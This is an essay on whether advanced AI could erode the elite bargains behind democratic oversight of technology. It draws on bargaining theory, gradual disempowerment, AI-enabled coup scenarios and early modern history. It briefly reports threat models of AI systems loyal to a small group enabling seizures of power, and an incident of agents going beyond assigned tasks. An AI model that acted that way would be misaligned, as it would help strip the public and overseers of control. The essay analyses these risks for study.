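# Whether advanced AI could unsettle the elite bargains behind democratic oversight of technology

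## How powerful groups keep the peace by sharing gains

An elite bargain is an arrangement, written or not, by which powerful groups refrain from fighting or overriding one another because each gains from it. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why generals, ministers and the very rich mostly obey courts and accept lost elections, even though they could often ignore them. Roughly, they obey because enough other people would make them worse off if they didn't. On this view, a law lasts about as long as the bargain that supports it.

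Democratic oversight of technology also rests on such bargains. Oversight is the power of legislatures, courts, regulators, the press and voters to learn what a technology's owners and users do, and to stop or correct them. Few of these bodies command any force of their own. New technologies have changed the balance among powerful groups before, and the worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) could do so again, faster than democracies learn to oversee it. To judge that worry, we need to know what holds the bargains together.

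### Why armed groups stop fighting

North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) offer a theory of such bargains in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*. They begin with a stateless population in which two "specialists in violence" live close together. Each protects a small circle of clients, and each is the other's greatest threat. They can't simply agree to disarm, because whoever disarms first may be killed. So they keep fighting, although both would be richer if they stopped.

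The two specialists can avoid war by recognising each other's control over certain land, labour and capital. Farmers whom nobody raids grow more, and each specialist collects the surplus from his own territory. That surplus is a rent, meaning income above what a person or firm would earn under open competition, usually because something keeps others out. Because war would destroy this rent, each specialist can believe the other's promise of peace without trusting him. Both keep their weapons to intimidate their clients and to deter each other from breaking the agreement. The two don't have to be equally strong, since even the winner of a war often ends up worse off than if he had never fought.

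The two specialists have a common interest in shutting newcomers out, because if a third armed band can take a share, their rents shrink and they have less reason to keep the peace. They can also use exclusion to win supporters. If they grant one merchant the sole right to trade across the border between them, he supports the regime because his income depends on it. Similar privileges for clergy, educators and governors create a dominant coalition, the groups that hold a society's armed, political and economic power and share its rents.

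North and colleagues call a society of this kind a limited access order, which keeps peace among elites by restricting who may form organisations and earn rents. The right to organise is among its most valuable privileges, because a group whose agreements the courts will enforce can do far more than the same people acting alone. They count nearly every state of the past ten thousand years as a limited access order, from the Roman Empire to most countries today.

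In one form of corruption common in many poorer countries, officials supply water below cost, and the households that get it owe them votes. Economists see this as a distorted price, but it is also one of the payments that hold the coalition together. Each new member makes the coalition harder to overthrow but leaves less for the rest, and beyond some point the shares are too small to keep anyone loyal. People outside the coalition have little protection, whatever their rights in written law, because it can survive without their support.

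Such an order stays peaceful only while each group's share of the gains matches its strength, and that strength changes over time. When a faction comes to believe it could take more by force than it now receives, the coalition must either give it a larger share or fight it.

### How competition can replace privilege

About two dozen countries, by the same estimate, keep order in another way. In these open access orders, anyone who meets impersonal rules may form firms, parties and associations, and competition restrains the powerful. But the winner of an election controls the army and the tax office, and it is not obvious what stops the winner from using them to ruin the losers.

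In this theory, several things keep a government within the rules. Only the state may use force, and the rules for using it are clear enough that people can see when the state breaks them. No single election puts everything at stake. The theory relies most, however, on organisations. Scattered individuals rarely resist a government, since each bears the burden of resisting and gains little from it. A union, a trade association or a church already gets people to act together, and can turn to politics when a government threatens its members, even if it was founded for another purpose. Governments that hand out privileges also lose money, because capital and skilled workers leave the country, tax revenue falls, and incumbents can no longer pay for what they promised voters.

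North and colleagues also argue that open politics and open markets need each other. A government that decides who may enter an industry will eventually stifle competition there, and elites who hold concentrated rents can use them to undermine political competition. In a qualification that matters a good deal for technology, they write that markets with free entry stay competitive unless the government favours one competitor or production has economies of scale, meaning that the largest producer has the lowest costs.

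On this account, a coalition that depends on excluding others would open up out of self-interest rather than principle, and every step must suit the coalition at the time it takes it. Three "doorstep conditions", all compatible with privilege, make the transition possible but not inevitable.

- **Law that binds elites.** Courts settle disputes among the privileged, and their rulings hold. The laws need not be fair. An earl and a bishop may have quite different rights, so long as the courts treat all earls alike.
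- **Organisations that outlive their members, the state included.** Roman emperors left wills that their successors ignored, and lenders to a medieval king knew that the next king might not pay. A state that cannot bind its own successors cannot guarantee anyone else's long-lived organisation either. Britain got round this by making the "king-in-parliament", a body that never dies, liable for the debt.
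- **Unified political control of the military.** This is the hardest to reach. A faction that commanded all the troops could strip the others of everything, so the others normally keep troops of their own. They will give them up only if they have some other means of punishing misuse of the army, such as wealthy and well-organised bodies that can withhold money. Neither Britain nor France met the condition until some time in the eighteenth century.

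Once all three conditions hold, members of the elite can deal safely with people they don't know, and some begin to profit from letting more people in. General incorporation laws later let anyone who met minimum requirements form a company, and wars that needed mass armies gave rulers a reason to widen the vote. This broader access could develop without anyone intending it, but it didn't always follow. Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy seem to have met the three conditions without completing the transition. In Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, the transition took roughly fifty years.

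### Why the speed of change matters

Fifty years leaves time to renegotiate, but the political scientist Robert Powell worked out what can happen when there is much less time. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he asks why two sides fight when fighting destroys part of the thing they are disputing, so that some peaceful division would leave both better off. One answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to honour it.

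In a simple example, two groups share an income of 100 a year. Either can start a fight that permanently gives the winner all the income, but the damage reduces that income to 80 a year. Both groups value each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, so a permanent income of 1 a year is worth 10 today. Peace is therefore worth 1,000 to the two groups together, and war 800. The group that is losing power currently has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth half of 800 to it, or 400.

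Suppose both groups can see that one group's chance of winning a fight will fall to 20% within a year. The rising group wants to avoid a fight, but it can hand over at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, it has no reason to give its weakened rival more than the rival could get by fighting then, which is 20% of 800, or 160. That is worth 144 today, so the most the rising group can credibly offer is 244. The weakening group expects more than that from fighting now, so it fights.

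Both sides lose by this, because a permanent equal split would give each 500, while each expects 400 from war. But in a year the rising group could get 640 by fighting, and no promise it makes today will stop it from demanding at least that much.

If the weakening group's chance of winning falls only to 45%, fighting next year would bring it 360, worth 324 today. It can therefore get up to 424 from peace, and peace holds. The rising group needs to give up only 76 of this year's 100 to keep its rival content. When the same fall from 50% to 20% is spread over six years, at five points a year, fighting never becomes worthwhile, even though the weakening group ends up just as weak.

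The figure of 244 depends on the assumption that the rising group makes every offer and the other group can only accept or fight. Powell makes this assumption in the simplest version of the model in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. The general condition in the 2006 article is more lenient and allows the rising group to credibly promise anything up to the point at which it would rather fight.

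| Weakening group's chance of winning next year | Value to it of fighting now | Best credible peace if the rising group makes every offer | Best credible peace on the lenient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 400 | 424 | 604 |
| 20% | 400 | 244 | 424 |
| 10% | 400 | 172 | 352 |

Under the lenient condition, a deal is still possible even if the chance falls to 20%, and war becomes certain only if it drops below one in six. The direction of the result is therefore more secure than any particular threshold. Large, fast shifts remove the room for agreement, but how soon they do so depends on bargaining power, which an outsider can seldom measure.

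Sometimes the parties are dividing something that is itself a source of power. Powell discusses a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its holder militarily stronger. Concessions don't start a war in this model as long as each one changes the odds of winning a war only a little, even though each invites another demand. War becomes a danger when the states bargain over something like a mountain pass, whose transfer shifts the odds all at once. If war destroys a fixed share of the prize, that shift has to be fairly large before fighting is certain. A technology that strengthens whoever controls it could shift the odds either gradually or all at once.

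It is unclear how often this happens outside the formal model. Powell is suspicious of how large the shift in power must be, because a group that sees itself weakening can usually spend more on arms and less on comfort. He calls the mechanism's real importance "an open question". The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where violence was not a threat. Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh studied state administrative procedure acts, which require every agency to give notice of its decisions, gather information and submit to judicial review. Democrats were more likely to pass these acts when they expected to lose control soon. This is weak support for a theory of war, but it is useful for studying oversight because it suggests that parties sometimes create oversight rules as insurance while they still have the votes.

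Fear of losing power can also lead rulers to block new technology. Powell finds the same cause in a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which rulers reject an innovation that would enrich the country because it would make them easier to replace.

### Constitutions that enforce themselves

A constitution has to manage this kind of danger at every election, with no outside power to enforce it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, concludes that democracy is stable only where officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. Whether they do depends on a coordination problem among citizens. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, reduces this problem to one sovereign and two citizens. The sovereign falls only if both citizens resist, and a citizen who resists alone ends up worse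 off. The sovereign can therefore rob one citizen and spare the second, or even share the takings with the second, who then has good reason not to resist.

Citizens also disagree about what counts as robbery, and a written rule helps by drawing a clear line. If both know where the line is, and each knows that the other knows, then each can infer that the other is likely to resist when the sovereign crosses it, so resisting becomes worth the risk. A sovereign who foresees this stays behind the line. In this account, the text of the constitution has force only because people use it to predict one another's behavior.

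Even a clear line fails if too much depends on who holds office. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, describe a "limit condition" under which a constitution must limit the stakes of power to survive, because powerful groups that feel threatened will support action outside it. Democratic constitutions adopted since 1789 have a half-life of only sixteen years, according to *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012).

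The United States is the great exception and the clearest warning. Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that, except over slavery, its democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. In 1860 voters elected Abraham Lincoln, whose party threatened the slave economy, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. Weingast, in *American Civil War Project*, interprets this as a case where the stakes had grown too high for the losers to accept. This reading is persuasive but uncomfortable, because the limit condition does not distinguish a group that deserves protection from one that is merely dangerous. The bargain that kept the peace before 1860 protected slaveholders because they had the power to wreck the union.

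This line of work may also look for the restraint in the wrong place. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* notes that in some past and present states, constitutional rules have had no effect on the rule of law, and it locates the check in the administrators whom rulers need to carry out policy. A king is constrained if his tax collectors refuse to collect, whatever the citizens think. The two accounts can fit together. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) argues that well-known laws coordinate officials much as they coordinate citizens. An official ordered to violate someone's rights has to guess whether colleagues will go along with it, and a well-known law makes their refusal easier to predict. In both accounts, rules constrain a ruler because the people the ruler depends on can refuse to cooperate.

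Acemoglu and Robinson give ordinary people a larger role. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only between a state too strong for society to control and one too weak to protect people from feuds, warlords or stifling custom. A country avoids both only if state capacity, the ability to tax, administer, enforce law and use force, grows to meet new problems and society's ability to organise and object grows with it. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

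This account is looser than Powell's and gives no threshold. But it does explain how a country can leave the corridor without any fight among its elites, simply because one side has stopped keeping up with the other. Theories centred on elites tend to miss this possibility.

### Is the open access order too good to be true?

The sharpest criticism of North, Wallis and Weingast comes from the political settlements school, a group of development scholars associated with the economist Mushtaq Khan. They study how a country's distribution of power determines which institutions work there, and they regard rents as a normal part of growth everywhere, sometimes harmful and sometimes useful. Gray (2015), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, argues that North, Wallis and Weingast's division into two orders retains an old ideal, because they accept that poor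 countries depend on rents but still judge them against a competitive market without rents. Gray also objects that they make the control of violence central to development and ignore how that control may affect people's rights and freedoms.

North and colleagues answer part of this by stating explicitly that rents exist in both orders. In an open access order, an inventor earns rents until competitors catch up, and lobbyists pursue them as they do everywhere. The orders differ in whether the political system depends on keeping competitors out. North and colleagues also grant that the historical record shows no clean break between the orders and that countries can slide back.

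That answers the cruder criticism, that they imagine rich democracies to be free of privilege. I think the criticism about the yardstick still holds in a different form. They insist that the two orders differ in kind rather than degree, which makes it hard to describe a democracy with open elections where a handful of firms earn large and lasting rents. For such a country, asking who earns the rents, who is shut out, and who could punish a breach of the rules is more useful than choosing between the two labels.

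### What oversight depends on

This theory was developed to explain why some countries grow rich, and it hardly mentions regulators, but it extends easily to them. When a legislature orders a company to hand over its safety records, the company complies if it expects a court to back the order. The ruling's effect depends on whether the executive will enforce it, and the executive will do so if it expects trouble from voters, rival parties and other firms for refusing. Each step depends on what one party expects another to do. In a limited access order, the same statute might be in force and change nothing, just as an election there can be held with the opposition excluded.

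Democratic oversight needs information as well as force. Legislators seldom discover for themselves what a technology is doing. They hear about it from competitors, unions, insurers, newspapers and university laboratories, which have their own income and their own reasons to look. If one company or ministry comes to employ most of the people who understand a technology, fewer and fewer outsiders will know what to inspect, even if the law on inspection doesn't change.

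Oversight can also fail because the government has become a partner. A ministry that relies on a firm for weapons, revenue or intelligence shares in the firm's rents, and it will hesitate to punish the firm for concealing a fault. Other groups may still object if the state needs something from them. The pace of growth also matters, because a legislature can rewrite its terms with an industry several times if the industry grows over a decade. If most of the growth comes in a single year, people losing influence have reason to use what they have left before the next negotiation, and those gaining it have little reason to agree to anything now.

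## Why AI might break these arrangements

In these theories, rulers keep their bargains because they need soldiers to hold territory, officials to carry out orders, and workers whose wages they can tax. This dependence on the population gives people bargaining power even where the law gives them little. The argument about AI is that machines could do the same work without rulers having to offer anything in return.

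The argument is that if AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and taxed workers, and governments and firms hand that work over to them, elites would need fewer people and perhaps fewer allies. The concessions that used to secure cooperation would no longer be worth making. Courts, legislatures and regulators, including the bodies that oversee AI, depend on the old bargains and would then lose power.

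Much of the dispute is about the first step in the argument, including how soon machines will do all this, but the later steps are less certain. It isn't obvious that people who lose their leverage will also lose their rights, and it is even less obvious that elites who no longer need the public could also manage without each other.

### How automation could undo the conditions for democracy

For about five thousand years, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, and some small Greek states kept it for about that long before losing it. This comparison is weak evidence that modern democracy will end, since some social changes, such as the spread of Christianity, have lasted far longer. But democracy's recent success is not enough reason to expect it to survive.

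Acemoglu and Robinson offer an explanation of why elites accept democracy. Elites resist it because it costs them power and exposes them to policies that poorer people prefer. Industrialization weakened this resistance. A car factory is harder to redistribute than a great estate because it is worth little in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from public schools because they need educated workers. Refusing democracy also became riskier, because crowds gather more easily in cities, early industrial states armed large numbers of ordinary men, and a stoppage in one industry could spread to others.

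If machines did nearly all the work, most of these conditions would reverse. Strikes would no longer stop production, and public schools would no longer raise profits. People without investments would live on welfare payments, so they would have more reason to demand redistribution, and redistribution would disrupt production less than breaking up a factory did. Elites would therefore have more to lose from democracy, and ending it would be less risky for them. The theory leaves out culture and fails to explain many countries, so it can't support a confident forecast. But it does explain why elites might want to end democracy, which other versions of the argument often don't.

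### States that can do without their citizens

Citizens influence a state deliberately, by voting or protesting, but also because it can't run without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that this reliance may protect people more than elections do. They add that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

One account is that AI could weaken these arrangements through taxes, force and law. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, so a government that relies on taxes has reason to keep its workers productive. If the profits of AI replaced wages as the main source of revenue, that reason would weaken (some writers call this the "intelligence curse"), as it does in states that rely on oil revenue. A government also can't badly mistreat the people from whom it recruits its police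 and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders to act against crowds that may include their relatives. Machines would not have that reason to refuse. Officials also soften rigid laws by using their judgement. If AI systems came to write and interpret the rules, citizens might need an AI even to find out what the law required of them.

Nobody has to plan this. States adopt AI because their rivals do, because it costs less than staff, and because an AI official, if its makers can control it, doesn't build its own power base. Kulveit and colleagues also question whether politics could repair the economic damage. If AI takes most jobs and the state taxes the profits to pay everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they lose political power, because they now depend on the state for their income and it no longer depends on them for revenue.

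Even so, a government that gets its revenue from AI profits depends on the few companies that own the data centres instead of on millions of workers, and those companies can bargain hard. Ordinary voters might do badly as a result, but the arrangement would still be an elite bargain.

The most direct statement of the whole argument comes from inside OpenAI, a frontier AI company. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on an OpenAI blog that gives the author's own views, describes the modern state as the outcome of long bargaining among the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. States needed people who were willing to serve in armies and police forces and to pay taxes. With autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres, Ball writes, "Power may therefore no longer require a society-wide bargain to be sustained". People could go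 on voting while this happened. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. Ball wants to set powerful actors against one another, as the American founders did, rather than spread power as thinly as possible.

Some people would welcome a state that needs less from its citizens. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), written from a classical liberal position, treats the state as a tragic necessity and finds it intriguing that AI might take over core state functions.

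Kulveit and colleagues show that advanced AI could make it easier for rulers to take back civil liberties, but ease alone doesn't give them a reason to do it. Fear of redistribution would give elites one. But constitutional rules hold partly because people expect one another to defend them, and those expectations could persist after people lose the power that first justified them. Citizens could also write protections into law while they still have leverage, much as Democrats in American states passed administrative procedure acts when they expected to lose control. How long citizens keep that leverage therefore matters as much as whether they eventually lose it.

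### A state that becomes total or falls apart

Samuel Hammond thinks the state could as easily become too weak as too strong for its people. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up their ideas of privacy, rebuild their homes with thicker walls, or accept an authority strong enough to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI is barely different from the glasses, because it can recognise people by their gait and detect bodies in a room from disturbances in the WiFi signal. Liberal democracy could then give way to an "AI Leviathan", which restores order through total surveillance, or the state could break up as private organisations take over security and other public services.

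The outcome depends on who adopts the technology faster. Hammond expects companies to be faster, partly because constitutional rights bind governments more tightly than firms. The Fifth Amendment, for example, protects Americans from self-incrimination in criminal cases. A federal law also stops employers from forcing staff to take lie detector tests, but nobody could enforce it if employers could detect lies from a secret recording of someone's face. Hammond therefore predicts that liberal governments will weaken relative to the rest of society and be tempted to clamp down once they notice.

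New York's taxi commission is a smaller example of such weakening. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in the city fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as ride-sharing apps grew. Competing private platforms, with their own ratings of drivers and passengers, took over much of the commission's work, although nobody abolished the commission. Oversight of AI could fail in the same way, with a regulator keeping all its legal powers over a part of the industry that no longer matters much.

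A theory that allows for both a total state and a collapsed one is hard to prove wrong, but it becomes more useful when it identifies which decisions push a government toward one or the other. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) try to identify those decisions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision-making task. They expect AGI to affect government through decisions inside agencies, the structure of those agencies, and the ways citizens tell the government what they want.

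AI could make agencies' decisions fairer. The US tax agency audits many poor families who claim a tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. A more capable system could handle the complicated returns of the rich. But it could also enforce every rule to the letter, and many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022, for example, the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do.

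Changes to the structure of agencies are more worrying for the theory of bargains. A single system could replace a hierarchy of officials, and Bullock and colleagues warn that this would give control to very few people unless someone deliberately designed it otherwise. If software collects taxes and obeys whoever runs it, no official is left to refuse an unlawful order. But designers could also build software that refuses unlawful orders more reliably than frightened officials do, so the design of these systems becomes a constitutional question.

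Citizens might let AI models of their preferences, called "digital twins", vote or comment on their behalf. This could give citizens more influence, but whoever chose the training data would have some control over the twins' votes and comments.

### Needing the public and needing one another

Writers often make two claims together, that elites will stop needing the public and that members of the elite will stop needing one another. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, and the two outcomes would affect oversight quite differently.

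Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes the strongest economic case that AI could end elites' need for other people. Owners of capital, skilled professionals and labourers have always depended on each other, and Carvalho argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would change this. Elites would then have reason to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms, and no reason to support a basic income for people without work. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for. In Carvalho's account, the industrial revolution avoided catastrophe partly because governments extended the vote and built welfare states.

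Carvalho also describes how market concentration could turn into political power. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own favourable legal regime. The companies use this advantage to buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries, and later partner with the state because of security concerns. They could then cut off a disfavoured firm, or a whole country, from essential software. The scenario combines government favouritism and economies of scale, the two things that North and colleagues said stop open markets from staying competitive.

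The market part of the argument depends on how well the leading firms can keep competitors out. By Carvalho's own account, a Chinese model from DeepSeek matched leading American ones in 2024. If rivals can always catch up cheaply, no company can threaten to cut anyone off for long. Even then, AI could end the mutual dependence between classes, because many competing AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one could.

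The claim that elites will stop needing one another appears most plainly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and close allies, any of whom may desert them. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI, loyal to one person or a small group, could replace all of these people, and after a seizure of power could also replace those who had helped carry it out. This would require AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025, and in most cases governments and armies would first have to put such systems in positions of trust.

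If AI made the public dispensable but elites still needed each other, the result might resemble a limited access order with very productive machines. The rich and powerful would still want courts to settle their own disputes, and they would want to inspect each other's AI. A general, for example, would want to know whose orders the president's drones follow. Elites would still oversee one another, but the public would learn only what some faction chose to reveal. If elites also stopped needing each other, no one could insist on an inspection.

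The second claim is much weaker than the first, at least for the near future, because someone who replaces people with machines comes to depend on whoever supplies the machines. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment that prints them. Data centres also need enormous amounts of electricity. A ruler with an automated army would depend on fewer partners than one with a human army, but each partner could do more damage by withdrawing support.

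A leader who needs allies to become powerful enough to do without them also faces a commitment problem, because the leader can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Allies who foresee this have good reason to withhold their help, which makes a seizure of power harder to organise. They may also strike first, as Powell's weakening group does when it expects a large loss of power within a year. Forethought draws the more hopeful lesson that even the most powerful leaders should favour strong protections while none of them knows who would win, because powerful actors can keep each other in check. Agreeing on such protections would be an ordinary elite bargain, and leaders would have to make it before power shifts.

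### Why institutions might cope

The best reply to these arguments accepts that AI is powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform.

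Evidence from government supports this view. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that adopted a system for detecting fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged as fraudulent didn't exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. The US government's 2023 inventory listed over 1,000 uses of AI, mostly for processing information and supporting decisions, and none involved agents doing varied, complex work by themselves. Both examples predate the best current systems, but the tax department's lack of a process was a human failure that a better model wouldn't have fixed.

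The pace of AI adoption matters because, as in Powell's model, a sudden shift in power can rule out deals that a gradual one allows. If organisations adopt AI slowly, workers, voters and legislators get several chances to renegotiate while they still have bargaining power.

This argument answers worries about sudden coups better than worries about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues assume only many sensible decisions to replace people, without any jump in AI's abilities. Such a slow process may never produce the crisis that makes anyone renegotiate. The average pace of adoption may also be the wrong measure, since a few security agencies could automate long before the typical company. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.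 Farrell points out in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out sweeping political consequences.

Hall (2026) goes further in *Building Political Superintelligence* and argues that AI could make democracy stronger. Research on American newspapers found that where coverage was more intensive, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. AI could do much more than a newspaper. An assistant working for one citizen might follow the school board, comment on proposed regulations, claim unpaid benefits and track what a representative does between elections. Legislators could use similar tools to understand what agencies and companies tell them.

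If AI assistants worked as intended, they would help scattered individuals resist a government. Because an assistant never tires, people would need much less effort to notice an abuse and find others with the same complaint. Oversight could then grow along with the power it has to check, as in the Red Queen effect.

Hall lists several obstacles. In Japan, AI models steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website more easily than they could read established newspapers. Small changes in wording reversed an AI's advice on shareholder votes. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they achieved almost nothing. These look like faults that engineers can reduce. A harder problem is that the company that makes a model controls every assistant that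 runs on it, and can change how those assistants behave. Hall asks what would happen if someone told an assistant to file a complaint against that company.

Information also doesn't guarantee leverage. A perfectly informed worker still has little bargaining power if a strike would stop nothing. Hall's argument is strongest while elections decide who commands the army and the tax office, because a better-informed vote then still affects who holds power.

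Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi distrust both the optimists and the pessimists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that we shouldn't expect AGI to produce a bureaucracy without humans, and they count Hall among the writers who oversimplify institutions. They think large language models reorganise relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies do. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, AI will change who depends on whom without ending dependence, which fits the evidence from the chip industry, though the new arrangement may not suit voters.

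A government that dismisses officials because it expects AI to take over their work weakens its own capacity, whether or not that happens. Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* describes speculation about AI as one of the justifications for the Trump administration's attack on the administrative state.

### Hammond's forecasts after three years

Hammond, unusually for this debate, attached dates to the argument. The forecasts in the third essay assume that the US government changes little or not at all. The first batch covers 2024 to 2027, most of which has now passed.

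| Forecast for 2024 to 2027 | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The news media and Hollywood turn on AI before anyone else | Largely right. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025. Some publishers made deals with AI companies instead, though Hall describes these as a patchwork. |
| Companies automate office and compliance work, with an effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Right about adoption, unsettled about the effect. JPMorgan is building an AI system to vote on $7 trillion of clients' assets, by Hall's account. |
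| Weakly agentic AIs leak onto the internet and spread intelligent malware | Partly right. Ball describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries. |
| Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications | Wrong so far. A small number of private companies own and run the infrastructure of advanced AI. |
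| Science starts to accelerate | Right where answers are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress there and much less on open-ended work. |

Hammond also expected AI to produce the vast majority of internet content within a few years. That prediction is hard to score because the result depends on whether one counts everything published online or only what people read.

The forecasts about technology and private companies have been more accurate than the forecast about government. This is consistent with a sequence whose early steps are under way, with little sign yet of the later ones. It doesn't refute the later steps, since Hammond expects the serious trouble after 2030. In his scenario, between 2032 and 2035, regulators can no longer track the economy, and the tax agency's audit rate collapses as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. After 2040, the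 United States survives as scattered small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing, in what would otherwise be a failed state.

The scenario ends with engineers in a private city about to switch on a superintelligent system that they know is dangerous, and no institution remains that could stop them. Hammond concludes that the order in which risks arrive matters. AI that weakens governments does limited harm by itself, but it may remove the institutions that people will need when a more dangerous AI appears. Most discussions of AI safety treat these two risks as separate problems. If Hammond is right, keeping regulators in place through the 2030s would improve safety, even if they do little about dangerous AI in the meantime.

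### What evidence would tell for each side

Tax records would be a good place to look for signs that elites need the public less. If the argument is right, governments will spend less on schools and health and respond less to voters where revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. If people in those places kept their services, or won larger payments through elections, that would be evidence against the argument. In armies and police forces, researchers could count the units that can act without a person who could refuse the order.

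Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose measuring the complexity of legislation, but this seems a poor measure because laws can grow complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

A useful test of the claim that elites will stop needing each other is how many independent parties could block an order by withholding chips, electricity, software or troops. That number would fall if one company or ministry gained control of all of these. It would rise if cheap models kept catching up with the best ones and more countries learned to make advanced chips.

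Kapoor and colleagues would be wrong about the pace if agencies began to give AI systems real authority within months of their release, or if AI agents soon did well at open-ended work. Hall's hopes would have much stronger support if even one citizen's AI assistant successfully pursued a complaint against the company that runs it. It would also count for something if legislators used AI to uncover facts that a company or ministry had tried to hide, but it would prove little if they only produced more text with it.

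Most of this evidence will take years to collect. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend studying earlier technological transitions, whose outcomes are already known. Rulers have come to need different people before, and sometimes fewer people, and historians can trace from the records what happened to the parliaments, courts and regulators of the time.

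## Gunpowder and the parliaments of early modern Europe

In 1500 most kings in Western Europe needed an assembly's consent to raise a new tax in at least some of their lands. These assemblies included the English Parliament, the Cortes of Castile, and the "estates" of the German principalities, where nobles, clergy and towns met. By 1789 more than half of the territories with such assemblies had absolute rulers who taxed as they chose. Over the same three centuries gunpowder changed how Europeans fought and what war cost them, and many historians have blamed it for the assemblies' decline. But the English Parliament was far more powerful in 1789 than in 1500, so gunpowder can't be the whole explanation.

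### What cannon did to the cost of war

A castle once gave a noble family some safety from its own king. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reports that once cannon spread after 1400, fortresses that had withstood year-long sieges could fall within hours. Italian engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, earth ramparts faced with brick that could absorb cannon fire, but few could afford to build them. When Louis XIV of France heard the price of the fortress at Besançon, he supposedly asked whether the builders had used gold. The new fortresses also made wars longer, because an army that won a battle still had to besiege one stronghold after another.

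Firearms also required training. During their revolt against Spain, the Dutch began to keep soldiers in garrisons and drill them continuously, and other governments followed. Between 1550 and 1780, England's armed forces roughly tripled, and Austria's army grew from 9,000 men to 253,000. After 1650, the naval powers kept permanent fleets too. Even a smaller eighteenth-century English warship cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Military costs regularly made up 80% or more of government spending.

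The historian Michael Roberts called these changes a "military revolution" in the 1950s, and Geoffrey Parker later defended the idea. De Re Militari's *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* suggests that the growing size of armies, and so their cost, may have affected society at large more than any particular weapon did.

Much of the cost of gunpowder warfare was fixed. A fortress costs about the same whether a county or a whole kingdom pays for it, so a ruler who could tax a kingdom could afford defenses that no local noble could match. This explains why local lords lost ground to central governments. It doesn't explain why so many assemblies lost ground to kings, since a parliament can also run a central treasury.

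### Why some states centralised and others gave up

War had been common in Europe long before 1500 without producing strong states. Gennaioli and Voth think the difference was how strongly money affected the chance of winning.

In the model, a country consists of many districts, and at first a local lord taxes each one. Each lord taxes the trade that crosses his district without regard to what his neighbours take, and the combined taxes stop much of it. A ruler who takes over the districts' taxes can set a single rate, revive trade and raise more money. But the lords lose their income, and the ruler can't credibly promise to compensate them later. He has to buy them off or crush them, starting with the weakest, and each further district costs more to take over than the last.

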